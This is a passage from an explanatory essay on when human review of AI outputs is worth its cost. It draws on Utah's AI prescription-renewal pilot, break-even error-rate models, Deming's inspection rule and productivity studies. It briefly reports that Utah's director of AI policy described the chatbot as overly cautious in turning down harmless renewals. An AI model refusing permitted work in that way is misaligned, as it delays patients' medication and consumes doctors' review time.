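# When human oversight erases the value of an AI service, and what partial supervision can save

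## What is partial supervision, and what is it meant to save?

In Utah, someone whose blood pressure prescription has run out of refills can renew it online through a chatbot made by Doctronic, a health technology company. The patient confirms their identity, the software looks up the prescription in a national database, and the chatbot asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. If the answers raise no concerns, the renewal goes to a pharmacy. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026) describes the process as taking "just a few minutes", available at any hour and currently free. A video visit with one of the company's doctors costs $39. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) cites a survey figure from the company's blog that puts the average wait for a new patient to see a doctor in major American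 cities at about 26 days. That comparison slightly overstates the time saved, since doctors often renew prescriptions for patients they already know without an appointment, though those patients still have to wait for someone to handle the request.

Now suppose that a doctor must approve each renewal before the pharmacy receives it, as in the first phase of the Utah pilot. The software still finishes its part in minutes, but the request then sits in a queue until a doctor reads and approves it. The patient still has to wait, though presumably less than without the software, and someone is again paying for a doctor's time. Whether the service is still worth having depends on how long the queue is, how much the doctor's time costs and how many mistakes the doctor catches.

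The doctor here is doing what people usually call human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. In *full review*, the strictest form, a person checks every output of the AI service before it takes effect. *Partial supervision* is any arrangement in which people check only some outputs, or check them only after they take effect. People hope it will keep most of the protection while giving up less of what made the service attractive.

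### What a check takes away

An AI service can beat a person doing the same work on cost, speed, opening hours, scale and privacy. A human check can reduce each of these advantages, but in different ways, so a supervision arrangement that preserves one may do nothing for another.

Cost is the simplest. Once the software exists, each additional renewal costs the company very little, but each doctor's review still takes the same amount of paid time. According to Medical Economics, Doctronic was charging $4 per renewal in January 2026 to cover identity checks and medical records. A few minutes of a doctor's time could easily cost more than that.

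Human review slows a service mostly because cases wait in a queue. A doctor may need only two minutes for a file, but if the doctor opens the queue twice a day, the patient waits for hours. A company can shorten the wait by paying reviewers to stand by. Similarly, a service that needs human approval can stay open overnight only if a reviewer is on duty.

Scale is harder to recover with partial supervision. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, envisions doctors managing thousands more patients than they can today. If a review takes a tenth as long as a visit, a doctor can cover ten times as many patients, but that is still far fewer than the software could serve on its own. In Utah, the reviewers come from the same supply of doctors that the service is supposed to relieve. In its proposal,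 part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the company notes that all but five of the state's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas.

Privacy works differently again. Alongside renewals, Doctronic runs a general health chat that its proposal describes as "private, anonymous, and free" by default. Some people will type things into such a chat that they would not tell a stranger, and a reviewer who reads the transcript is a stranger. Reading it next week does not help. Reading fewer transcripts does, though every user then knows that theirs might be among the few. (Renewals are less delicate in this respect, because the patient has already handed over an identity document and can expect medical staff to see the file.)

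Most of these advantages are still unproven for the Utah service. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotal feedback about features such as round-the-clock availability, immediate answers and support in several languages.

### Ways of checking less

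Partial supervision comes in three basic forms, which an organisation can combine.

- *Sampling* means checking a randomly chosen share of outputs. In the last phase of the Utah plan, doctors would look at 5–10% of each month's renewals.
- An *escalation trigger* is a rule or score that decides which cases go to a person. Staff at the driverless taxi company Waymo do not watch its cars continuously; as Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains, they answer when a car's software sends a request for information.
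- *Asynchronous review* is review that does not happen while the AI is working. A doctor who reads the renewal file after the chat has ended is reviewing asynchronously; a doctor who sits in on the chat is not.

Asynchronous review has two kinds, which affect the user differently. Under *hold for approval*, a person must approve the output before it takes effect, as with a renewal that sits in the doctor's queue. Under *retrospective review*, the output takes effect first and a person checks it afterwards. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes an example from education, where tutors read records of students' conversations with an AI and give feedback on its answers.

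Both kinds let the reviewer work through a batch at a convenient time. Hold for approval makes the user wait, while retrospective review removes the wait but puts the user at risk, since the pills may be in the bag before anyone has looked at the file. If reviewers check everything, both kinds take the same amount of reviewer time. Retrospective review of every output therefore preserves the service's speed and opening hours but saves no money, and a backlog grows if the service expands faster than its staff.

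Sampling and triggers determine which outputs a person reviews, and when to review them is a separate choice. A clinic could hold flagged cases for approval and sample the rest a week later. Holding every output for approval is full review. Reviewing every output afterward still counts as partial supervision, because no output has to wait for approval. The Utah plan uses all of these methods in turn, with triggers throughout. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) lists the triggers: cases outside the guidelines, clinical complexity and conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

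Much of the literature classifies oversight by the person's role. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human *in* the loop approves each decision, a human *on* the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Full review puts a person in the loop, triggers come close to putting one on the loop, and sampling mostly serves someone over the loop. These matches are loose, and the labels don't show whether the user has to wait.

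### Mistakes that get through

Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the list of renewable drugs includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Suppose the chatbot renews a blood thinner for such a patient. The renewal is a wrong output, which a doctor might spot and stop before it causes harm. If nobody catches it and it takes effect, it is an *escaped error*.

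Errors can escape even when a person reviews every output, because reviewers miss some of them. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects. A doctor who reads ten bad renewals and stops seven of them has a catch rate of 70%, and the other three still reach the pharmacy. The catch rate depends on the information in the file as well as the reviewer's skill and attention. If the patient never mentioned the ulcer, the file looks clean, and a doctor who sees only the file will probably approve the renewal too.

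A service can also make the less frightening mistake of turning down a harmless renewal. In Utah, such a case goes to a doctor, so the mistake uses up reviewer time. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told the newspaper that Doctronic had been overly cautious in this way.

### What the check is for

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers who ask for a human in the loop rarely say what that human is supposed to do, so nobody can tell whether adding one has worked. They count nine possible roles. One is correcting errors, but others have little to do with accuracy, such as giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person it affects, taking the blame or preserving a job. Another is slowing the process down, in which case the delay is intended.

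Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the human supplies training data. This helps explain why people who use the phrase have different arrangements in mind.

The purposes of oversight that matter most to a service's value are stopping bad outputs, measuring how often the system errs, improving it, and assigning responsibility. A design can be very good at one of these and useless for another. A doctor who reads a random one in twenty renewals will, over time, get a fair picture of how often the system errs, but about nineteen in twenty of the bad renewals will go out unread. An escalation trigger may stop many of the worst cases, but it is designed to flag unusual cases, so their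 error rate is a poor guide to the rest, and the reviewer learns nothing about wrong outputs that it didn't flag.

Human review can help improve a system even when it comes too late to prevent a particular harm. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone halts or overrides a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies many outputs to retrain or redesign the system. (They add a compliance layer for enforcing legal and contractual duties.) A tutor who reads last week's chats may be too late to help the student who got a bad explanation, but may well help the next one. The same review can also serve both purposes. The Utah doctors were there to approve or stop renewals, but they also judged some of the system's refusals too cautious. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program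 in Utah* that the company could tune the system to approve more in response.

Responsibility is the exception, because an organisation can assign it without anyone checking anything. Under the Utah agreement, a clinician can be the named prescriber for a renewal without playing any other part in it or dealing with the patient, and the state promises not to discipline the clinician for that. A person can also have the job of checking but approve everything out of habit. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* argues that this kind of approval step provides no oversight at all. It is about the worst arrangement available, because the company still pays for the reviewer's time, the user still waits, and errors still get through, but now there is a person to blame for them.

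### Where full review is harmless, and where it is ruinous

Imagine a law firm that uses AI to draft four large contracts a month. A partner reads every line, as they would with a junior lawyer's draft. Full review suits this work because there are few contracts, a mistake could cost millions, and nobody needs a contract within the minute. The firm uses AI to save drafting time, and it still saves that time when a partner reviews everything.

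Speed can also be worth nothing in a service that handles many more cases. Crootof and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency let an automated system charge people with fraud and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. The system was prone to error, and after a class action the state committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud. Involving a person costs money, but there is no value in accusing people of fraud faster, and a false accusation can take away a person's pay.

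Full review is also harmless where checking takes only a glance. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, suggest that chatbots and image generators found customers early because people can check the output intuitively, with effort that is negligible next to its value. Someone who asks for a picture of a lighthouse can see at once whether they got one. The user does the reviewing, so the output doesn't have to wait in a queue or go to a stranger.

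Taxis are the opposite case. In February 2026 Waymo had 3,000 vehicles, gave over 400,000 rides a week and had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time. After investigating remote assistance operations in the United States, Senator Markey's office argued in a report that a fully driverless car needs far more rigorous remote safeguards than one with a human backup behind the wheel. Putting a backup in every car might well be safer, but the company would then have to pay for an attentive driver on every ride, as an ordinary taxi company does, as well as the sensors.

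Software agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, have the same problem. Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents generate actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. A person who has to approve every step can keep up only by approving without reading. AI can also produce thousands of lines of code in minutes, while a reviewer goes through them one at a time. Murray writes in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that often "the code ships anyway." When full review is impractical, the realistic alternative to partial supervision is often no supervision.

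Prescription renewals fall in between. There are many of them, and most are routine, but a few are dangerous. A patient with a week of pills left can wait for a doctor, but one who has run out may start missing doses. For a service like this, the answer depends on numbers, most importantly the *break-even error rate*, the AI error rate below which checking an output costs more than it saves.

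## When does checking every output cost more than it is worth?

Six quantities determine that rate. Each describes a single case, with costs in minutes of a worker's time. The example values are for an imaginary job in which mistakes are expensive and reading the AI's work takes nearly as long as doing it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| h | time a person needs to do the task alone | 60 minutes |
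| r | time to review the AI's output | 45 minutes |
| q | the AI's error rate | 5% |
| s | the reviewer's catch rate | 80% |
| R | time to repair an error the reviewer has caught | 10 minutes |
| c | cost of an escaped error | 2,000 minutes |

If an escaped error takes up 2,000 minutes, someone loses about four working days. Suppose also that the AI costs nothing to run and that a person working alone gets the task wrong 0.2% of the time.

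A person working alone then spends 60 minutes on each case, and errors add an average of 4 minutes (0.2% of 2,000), for a total of 64. If the AI's output goes out unreviewed, there is no initial work, but errors add an average of 100 minutes per case (5% of 2,000). Under full review, someone spends 45 minutes on every case. In 4% of cases (80% of 5%), they find an error and spend ten minutes repairing it, which adds an average of 0.4 minutes per case. In another 1%, they miss the error, which adds an average of 20 minutes. The total for full review is therefore 65.4 minutes per case.

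If the AI is going to do the work anyway, reviewing its output saves almost 35 minutes a case. But having a person do the job without the AI would save slightly more time.

The general rule takes one more step. Every review costs r. It pays off only if the output is wrong and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability q × s, and then a repair costing R replaces a loss costing c. Review beats no review when

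q × s × (c − R) > r

In the example, the left side is 79.6 minutes and the right side is 45. Solving for q gives a break-even error rate of r ÷ (s × (c − R)), or about 2.8% here.

That comparison leaves out the person who could have done the job alone. Full review erases the value of the service when

r + q × s × R + q × (1 − s) × c ≥ h + (human error rate) × c

With the other values fixed, this happens once the AI's error rate reaches about 4.7%. Full review is therefore the cheapest arrangement only between 2.8% and 4.7%. It is cheaper to release the AI's work without review below that range, and to stop using the AI above it.

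### Higher stakes can favour the person

In the example, full review takes the least time overall only when an escaped error wastes between about 1,135 and 1,825 minutes. Below that range, unreviewed AI takes the least time. Above it, having a person do the work does, although organisations that worry about serious mistakes often insist on full review. The reviewer misses a fifth of the AI's errors, so 1% of reviewed outputs are still wrong, five times the person's own error rate. That difference matters more as each error wastes more time.

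The result is also sensitive to small changes. If the reviewer could read each output in 43 minutes instead of 45, or caught 82% of errors instead of 80%, full review would be better than having the person do the work. Few organisations know their own review times and catch rates that precisely.

They usually know even less about c, the cost of an error. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, suggests calculating the break-even cost by dividing the minutes a tool saves per task by the extra errors it lets through per task. Unreviewed AI in the example saves 60 minutes per case and lets through 4.8 more errors per hundred cases than the person does, so it is worth using only if c is less than 1,250 minutes. Lijo applies the same division to a published experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants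 without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The tool was worth using on that task only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time.

A better AI cannot fully solve the problem either, because review time limits the gain. Even if the AI in the running example never made a mistake, a firm that reviewed everything would still spend 45 minutes on a 60-minute job, and its staff would work at most a third faster. Lijo compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, under which the part of a job that nobody can speed up restricts the speed of the whole.

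### Why reviewing a random fifth does not help

Reviewing only some of the outputs is a compromise between full review, which may take too much time, and no review, which may be too risky. If the firm reviews a random 20%, those cases take 65.4 minutes each and the rest take 100, for an average of about 93. That is better than no review, but worse than full review and much worse than having the person do the work.

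No other share does better than checking every case. When the cases are all alike and each check takes the same time, every additional check saves the same expected amount, here 34.6 minutes. The average time per case, in minutes, is therefore 100 minus 34.6 times the share reviewed, which is lowest when every case is checked. If the AI's error rate were below 2.8%, even one check would be expected to take more time than it saved.

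Manufacturers have known this result for decades as the all-or-none rule of W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes the rule as given in Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. The rule divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. If the share of bad parts is below that ratio, the manufacturer inspects no parts; if it is above, the manufacturer inspects every part. The ratio is the same as the earlier break-even error rate for an inspector who never misses a defect.

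Deming describes a company that built televisions from integrated circuits. Testing a circuit cost 30 cents, and repairing a set with a bad one cost $30, so testing paid only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, so by testing every circuit the company lost almost 30 cents on each, or nearly $18 per television. By contrast, checking a transaction in a department store cost 25 cents, and correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in a thousand was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store should have checked them all.

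Deming's rule assumes that a final test catches every product with a bad part before it ships, which caps the cost of a missed defect at the cost of a repair. Most AI services have no such test. If the chatbot in Utah wrongly renews a blood thinner, the patient may be the next person to find out. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), a post on Michel Baudin's Blog, calls Deming's formula "logically unimpeachable" but notes that the cost of accepting a defect is hard to assess, since most of it is damage to the company's reputation.

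The same post shows how little protection a random sample can give. Its example is a supplier that has delivered a million parts with three defects. If nobody inspects a new batch of 1,000 parts, it has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Inspecting about 250 parts and finding nothing wrong raises that chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, so it reaches 99.7% after 260 inspections and 99.9% after 760.

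### What can justify partial review

Deming's rule also assumes that the supplier's process is stable, with a defect rate that does not vary much from batch to batch. Someone has to keep inspecting a few parts to confirm this, so even "no inspection" in Deming's sense requires some inspection. Full inspection can also last longer than planned. In the *Journal of Quality Technology* in 1985, Papadakis described factories that hoped to improve their processes enough to stop inspecting everything. In several cases, they had not succeeded after a long time and had to continue full inspection indefinitely.

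The straight line depends on identical cases, a fixed cost per check and checks that do nothing except stop the errors they find. Partial review makes sense when at least one of those conditions fails, or when full review is impossible:

- A check can provide information. Nobody can compare the AI's error rate with the break-even rate without measuring it, and the rate may change after a software update.
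- A check can change someone's behaviour. A supplier whose fee depends on a random audit has a reason to take care over all of its output, including the part that nobody reads.
- Cases can differ in risk. If most of the errors fall in a recognisable minority of cases, reviewing those saves far more than reviewing a random selection.
- Reviewers can run out. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that expert checking cannot keep pace with AI output, which makes "rationing and sampling" inevitable. A firm in that position reviews as much as it can, and would gladly review more.
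- Someone may be able to undo the error later. In that case a late check still prevents part of the loss.

None of these reasons applies to the running example as it stands. A firm that reviews 20% of those outputs because that seems like a sensible compromise pays for reviewers and still loses 29 minutes a case compared with having a person do the work.

### Letting the reviewer decide how long to look

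So far, each review has taken a fixed 45 minutes. Real reviewers can skim, or stop early when an output looks fine. Lijo models this choice with search theory, which B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

In Lijo's model, a reviewer checks an output for an error. If there is one, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen, so most of the benefit comes early.

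The reviewer should go on looking for as long as another minute is expected to save more than a minute. What it saves depends on the chance that the output contains an error they haven't yet found. Multiply that chance by 1/κ, the rate at which they find errors, and by c − R, the saving from finding one. The result falls to exactly one minute when the chance of a remaining error is

κ ÷ (c − R)

Lijo uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, which means an escaped error takes ten hours to sort out. The threshold error rate is then 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. If the AI's error rate is lower, the reviewer should not check at all. If it is higher, the best checking time is κ × ln(error rate ÷ threshold).

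| AI error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

Surprisingly, the share of outputs that go out wrong (last column) stays the same as the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 1%. The reviewer always stops checking at the same remaining risk, so a better AI only shortens the checking, by about 11.5 minutes for each tenfold fall in the error rate. Further improvement reduces escaped errors only once the AI's error rate drops below the threshold and checking stops. Until then, if the better AI attracts more customers, the total number of escaped errors rises.

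Easier checking reduces escaped errors. If sources and tests let the reviewer find errors twice as fast, the threshold halves to about 0.42%, and escaped errors also halve.

A flexible review time helps the running example a little. Suppose its reviewer follows the same kind of curve, with 45 minutes enough to catch 80% of errors. The best checking time is then about 35 minutes. The catch rate falls to 72% and escaped errors rise to 1.4%, but the total drops from 65.4 minutes to 64.0, which matches the person's total. The break-even error rate also falls, from 2.8% to 1.4%, because a brief review can be worthwhile when a full 45-minute review isn't. The reviewer still spends the same length of time on every output, so this result doesn't support reviewing only a random sample.

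### What Lijo's result depends on

The finding that the rate of escaped errors stays constant depends on five assumptions. Each output has at most one error that matters, repairs always work, and the chance of finding an error follows the exponential curve. The reviewer decides in advance how long to look and does not stop at the first problem. The reviewer also knows the AI's true error rate and chooses the time that minimises everyone's costs, including those that fall on other people later.

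If the reviewer stops at the first error found, the pattern roughly holds. Lijo calculates an escaped-error rate of 0.60% when the AI's error rate is 30% and 0.84% when it is 2%, so a better AI lets slightly more errors through. If the detection curves have a different shape, the logarithmic rule fails and the rate of escaped errors no longer stays constant. The model also leaves out false alarms, which take up the reviewer's time without preventing any errors.

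Lijo confirmed the algebra in simulations and tested two other predictions on an AI reviewer, but lists the prediction that escaped errors stay constant as untested. That prediction is a good reason not to assume that a better AI will mean fewer mistakes for users, but it is weak evidence about what reviewers in a clinic or law firm do.

The assumption that the reviewer knows the error rate is doubtful in practice, since proving that an AI is wrong less than 0.85% of the time takes hundreds of checks that find no errors. Underestimating the rate can lead to *over-reliance*, which means accepting a wrong AI output because the reviewer trusts the system or does not look closely. Suppose the AI errs 10% of the time and the reviewer believes the figure is 1%. They check each output for less than a minute instead of twelve, and 8.5% of outputs go out wrong instead of 0.85%. Timing the work would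 show a saving of about 12 minutes per task, but once the escaped errors are counted, the firm loses 33.5 minutes per task compared with a reviewer who knew the true rate. A reviewer who believes the AI is ten times worse than it is wastes only about seven minutes.

The reviewer may also have no reason to care about all the time lost to an uncaught error. If the error wastes 600 minutes but only 60 of them are the reviewer's, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile for the reviewer rises from 0.85% to 10%. A reviewer who considers only their own time will therefore not check an AI that is wrong 5% of the time.

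### When the worker and the employer want different things

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies that conflict. In its model, a worker chooses how often to hand a task to the AI and how much effort to spend checking the result. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task by hand and may also get it wrong. The worker and the employer each have their own gains from success and losses from failure, and the worker may bear most of the effort.

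As in Deming's rule, the best choice is usually all or nothing. For a given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes in a straight line with the share of tasks delegated, so the worker should delegate every task or none. A tiny change in the worker's skill or the AI's quality can reverse the slope of that line and switch the worker from one extreme to the other. In an extension, Huang and colleagues obtain partial delegation by making the cost of delegating nonlinear.

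In the paper's illustrative example, the worker does the task correctly 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and also loses 30% of whatever the worker loses to effort. A worker who loses 1.3 points to effort when doing the task by hand, and who is too poor at spotting errors to bother checking the AI's output, nets 3.2 points from working by hand and 3.1 from delegating. This worker therefore works by hand, which gives the employer about 7.1 points.

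Then the AI improves from 65% to 66%. Delegating now earns the worker slightly more than 3.2 points, so they hand over everything. The employer's value falls to about 5.2, even though the AI is better and the worker has made no error of judgement. With a colleague who has the same costs but can catch about 60% of the AI's errors, the employer would get about 8.8.

In Lijo's main model, harm comes from over-reliance. A worker who knows the AI's error rate and weighs all the consequences never lets more errors through because the AI improved. Huang and colleagues show that a worker with accurate beliefs can cause similar harm if someone else bears most of the harm from mistakes. An employer who sees careless checking might therefore train reviewers on the AI's weaknesses when the real problem is what they gain or lose from a mistake. In the model, though, stronger incentives for workers can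 help over one range and hurt over another.

The payoffs in that example are invented, and the paper is mainly theoretical. It explains how a better AI could lead to worse work, but gives little information about how often this happens. It still offers services that rely on reviewers the useful advice that skill at checking may matter more than skill at the original task.

### Does checking limit how much AI can do?

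A reviewer in the running example has 480 minutes in a working day. They can finish eight cases in that time by doing the task alone, or ten or eleven by reviewing the AI's work. A faster or cheaper AI would not increase that number. In any service that keeps full review, the number of reviewers limits how many cases can be completed.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, February 2026) makes this argument about the whole economy. It holds that growth is now limited by "human verification bandwidth", people's capacity to check what AI has done and take responsibility for it, rather than by intelligence.

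In the model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result is the reviewer's wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn the true outcome, divided by the reviewer's experience. A task is safe to automate if the AI is cheaper than a worker and verification costs less than someone is willing to spend on it. As computing power grows without limit, the AI becomes cheap enough for every task, and the share of work that firms can safely automate is then the share people can afford to verify.

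Verifying an output includes waiting to see whether it was right, as well as the time spent reviewing it. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code does not compile, while a venture capitalist may wait years to find out whether an investment was sound. The paper counts that delay as a cost even if the review itself takes an hour, because the reviewer remains responsible until the result is known. It also predicts that experienced reviewers will become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by doing it at a junior level, and firms automate junior work first.

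The mechanism is plausible, but the paper does not calibrate it to data. It takes wages, the budget for checking and the growth of computing power as given. If one input can grow forever and human time cannot, human time must eventually become the limit. The paper does not estimate when that would happen or how much it would reduce growth.

The cost of checking may also fall. A press release, MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), describes the time a person needs to check AI work as "fixed by biology" and warns of the consequences if nobody tries to expand that capacity. Yet in the paper's formula, anything that reveals mistakes sooner lowers the cost of checking, as does practice on simulated cases, which can build experience without junior jobs. The paper also acknowledges that some answers, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than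 to find. Using AI to check AI looks less promising in the paper, because the two systems may share the same blind spots. The model includes a large penalty for this, but its size is an assumption.

The paper's formula for the cost of verification omits the AI's error rate, so it gives the same cost for an AI that is wrong once in a million cases as for one that is wrong once in ten. In the calculation for a single service, however, the error rate determines whether anyone needs to check at all, and in Lijo's model, checking time falls to zero as the AI improves. If AI systems become reliable enough, a service's error rate could fall below its break-even point, and the service could grow without hiring more reviewers.

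Only services that can measure their error rate have that option. A company that renews prescriptions can have doctors examine a batch and count the mistakes. A company that uses AI to choose its corporate strategy may wait years to learn whether one decision was wrong, and by then it will probably be using a different AI. The claim that verification limits growth is most convincing for work like this, where nobody can tell whether the AI's error rate is above or below break-even.

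## How much time does full review take, and how many errors does it catch?

The worked example of the 60-minute job used made-up figures: a review took 45 minutes and caught 80% of errors. Researchers have since measured review times and catch rates in several kinds of work, though rarely both in the same study. Their findings on time are mixed and have changed as AI has improved. The catch rates they found are mostly below 80%.

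### How a hundredfold speed-up shrinks

According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), leading AI models could do professional tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". OpenAI acknowledged that those figures cover only the model's running time and usage fees. The tasks came from GDPval, a test that professionals in 44 occupations built from their own work, such as legal briefs and nursing care plans.

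Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, put the human back into the calculation. On 220 of the tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the work, and experts who graded an AI's version needed 109 minutes on average to assess it. The paper then imagines an expert who gives the task to the model, reviews the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole job from scratch. The expected time is

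model time + review time + (1 − success rate) × expert time

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, and its work beat a human expert's 39% of the time. If the expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each attempt and 404 minutes redoing each of the other 61% of tasks, the average time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The expert then works 1.12 times as fast as without AI. An expert who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough works 1.39 times as fast.

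| Model | Success rate | Model time alone | One attempt, then redo | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models but the only one that slowed the expert down, because seven times out of eight the expert spent 109 minutes reviewing work that turned out to be unusable. Under this formula, a single attempt saves time only if the success rate is above about 28%, which is the combined model and review time divided by the time the expert would take to do the task alone.

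Even if GPT-5 never failed, the expert would still spend 109 minutes on review and the model would take 4.5 minutes, so the speed-up could not exceed 404 ÷ 113.5, or about 3.6. Lijo gives the same limit. A model that answered instantly would raise the limit only to 3.7.

Some of the paper's assumptions make AI look worse than it is, and others make it look better. The calculation assumes that an expert redoes every losing output from scratch, but when other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing outputs, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar". It also leaves out the time that firms spend reviewing work by people. Both of these count against AI. In AI's favour, the calculation assumes that the expert always recognises a bad output, although the human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. It also leaves out the harm done by catastrophic failures. Experts put roughly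 3% of GPT-5's failures in this category, which includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud.

Models have improved much on GDPval since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports a score of 70.9%, counting ties with the human expert as successes, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9%. Neither gives a new review time. If review still takes 109 minutes and the model is as fast as GPT-5, the 84.9% score implies a speed-up of about 2.3 with one attempt. The speed-up would be nearer 2 if the model is slower, which is possible because OpenAI put GPT‑5.2 at only a little over 11 times an expert's speed.

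That is a real saving, but review becomes a larger share of the time that remains. With GPT-5, review takes up about 30% of the expert's 360 minutes, and most of the rest is spent redoing failed work. At the GPT‑5.5 score, review takes up more than 60% of a much shorter total. Further progress on the tasks can remove only the hour or so still spent redoing failed work.

### Programmers with and without AI

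GDPval's speed-ups are calculated, since nobody timed an expert going through the whole process. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did time 16 developers on 246 bug fixes and other jobs in software projects they knew well (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). METR randomly chose the jobs on which they could use AI. Jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

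The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Checking therefore caused some of the slowdown, but how much is unclear from the trial, because developers also spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and trying suggestions they later threw away.

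The 19% figure is also less precise than it sounds. Lijo reanalysed the public data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the averaging method, or 34% without a correction for a chance imbalance between the two groups of jobs. Each job was done only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody can tell which jobs AI sped up. From these data, AI could have sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of them.

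That trial is now out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second one with newer tools, in which 57 developers did more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

METR itself considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. *Assessing heterogeneity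 in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a forum analysis, tries to account for the missing tasks and developers and estimates a speed-up of about 20%, using values that its author deliberately chose to lean high.

So the early slowdown is poor evidence about AI tools today. But a developer's own speed doesn't include the time someone else usually spends reviewing the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a survey of research on AI-written software, cites data that the company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but the time colleagues spent reviewing their changes and the number of bugs per developer had both grown several times faster than those gains. The data are observational, so other changes at the same companies may explain part of these increases.

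Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports a similar result from a poll of office workers by Foxit, a document software company. Executives estimated that AI saved them 4.6 hours a week and that they spent 4 hours and 20 minutes validating its output. Other users estimated that they saved 3.6 hours and spent 3 hours and 50 minutes checking, a small net loss. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged even the direction of AI's effect, which is a good reason to distrust such estimates. It is also unclear whether respondents had already subtracted their checking time from the hours they reported saving.

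### Drafts in the doctor's inbox

Replies to patient messages are a cleaner test of full review, because a clinician reads each AI draft and nothing goes out until the clinician sends it. The medical record software also logs how long people spend reading and writing.

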